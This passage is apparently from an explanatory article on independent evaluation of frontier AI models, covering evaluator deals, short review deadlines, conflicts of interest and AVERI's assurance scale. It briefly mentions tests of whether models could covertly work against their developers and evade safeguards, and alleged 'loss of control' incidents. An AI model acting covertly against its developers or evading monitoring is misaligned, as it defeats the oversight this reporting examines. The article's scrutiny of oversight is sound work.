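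When NPR asked about the conflict for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that did not mention it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, so Anthropic would not pay these reviewers but would still appoint them.

OpenAI's four evaluators have different jobs. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR will therefore examine the training process, which the Hugging Face investigation had excluded. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, so its work is the closest to a second hazard analysis. Goodfire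 will help analyse and debug models during training. That may be very useful, but OpenAI should have someone else review the models Goodfire helped to correct.

The agreements also support OpenAI's commitments under the voluntary White House accord. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", among other steps. Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

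California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced the agreements. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI had put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit may force a company to hand over documents it would not have shown an invited reviewer, so the case could eventually provide evidence that no voluntary agreement has.

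### Short deadlines and close ties

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, but received four and narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

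Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says AI companies have enough bargaining power to nearly dictate the terms of outside evaluations. He wants the law to require these evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law could set the length of an evaluation, but there would still need to be enough evaluators. NPR reports one estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

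In such a small field, personal ties are hard to avoid. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It also acknowledges that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Excluding them all might leave reviewers who are independent but unable to follow the evidence, so disclosure may be the best remedy for personal ties. It is a poor remedy for a commercial partnership, because a company can avoid one by choosing a different evaluator.

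Disclosure also helps readers judge what a favourable result covers. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research but did not assess its alignment. A customer who read only that the model had been evaluated by METR might assume METR had checked both.

### Where current practice falls on AVERI's scale

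Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. He and more than 30 other researchers have proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4, the highest, would be reliable enough to support treaties between countries that do not trust one another.

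The researchers made that judgement before the embedded evaluators arrived. An evaluator with an employee's access would have much more than restricted access to a model, so the best arrangements may now exceed Level 1 on that point. SecureBio's four days with Astra, however, fit Level 1 well. Even broad access gives outsiders little assurance until the evaluator publishes what she found and what she could not check, and Accenture's terms for publishing are not yet settled.

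Brundage expects that insurers, investors and large customers could demand audits even if governments do not. That would give evaluators some of the bargaining power they lack, although an insurer might care more about losses it must cover than about harm to people outside the contract. AVERI itself has ties to the industry, as it accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies and funding from the AI Underwriting Company.

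### A few cases, all by consent

METR's three reviews of Anthropic all agreed with the company's conclusion. This could mean that Anthropic assesses its models well, or that an invited reviewer tends to give the company the benefit of the doubt. The results fit both explanations, because there has been no catastrophe to compare them against and no company has refused a review but still opened its records.

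Companies also choose whether to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside AI companies, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had agreed to participate. A developer with worse records has more reason to decline, so nobody can estimate from these four how an average developer would fare, let alone one that objected.

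It is also hard to tell what the outside reviewers added. Anthropic's own reviewers were criticising the drafts at the same time as METR, so some of the revisions might have happened anyway. The correction about training pressure is the best evidence that outside review had its own effect, because Anthropic made it after METR asked a specific question. The second batch of Hugging Face transcripts is similar evidence, since OpenAI supplied it after the investigators described what was missing. Both cases still depended on the company being willing to answer.

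A developer could produce better evidence without waiting for an accident. If its next risk report had ten sections, it could finish them all, choose five at random, and send only those to an outside reviewer with full access. A year later, a different team could search all ten for errors and omissions without knowing which five the reviewer had seen. Ten sections would be enough to detect only a large difference between the two groups, but several developers could combine their results.
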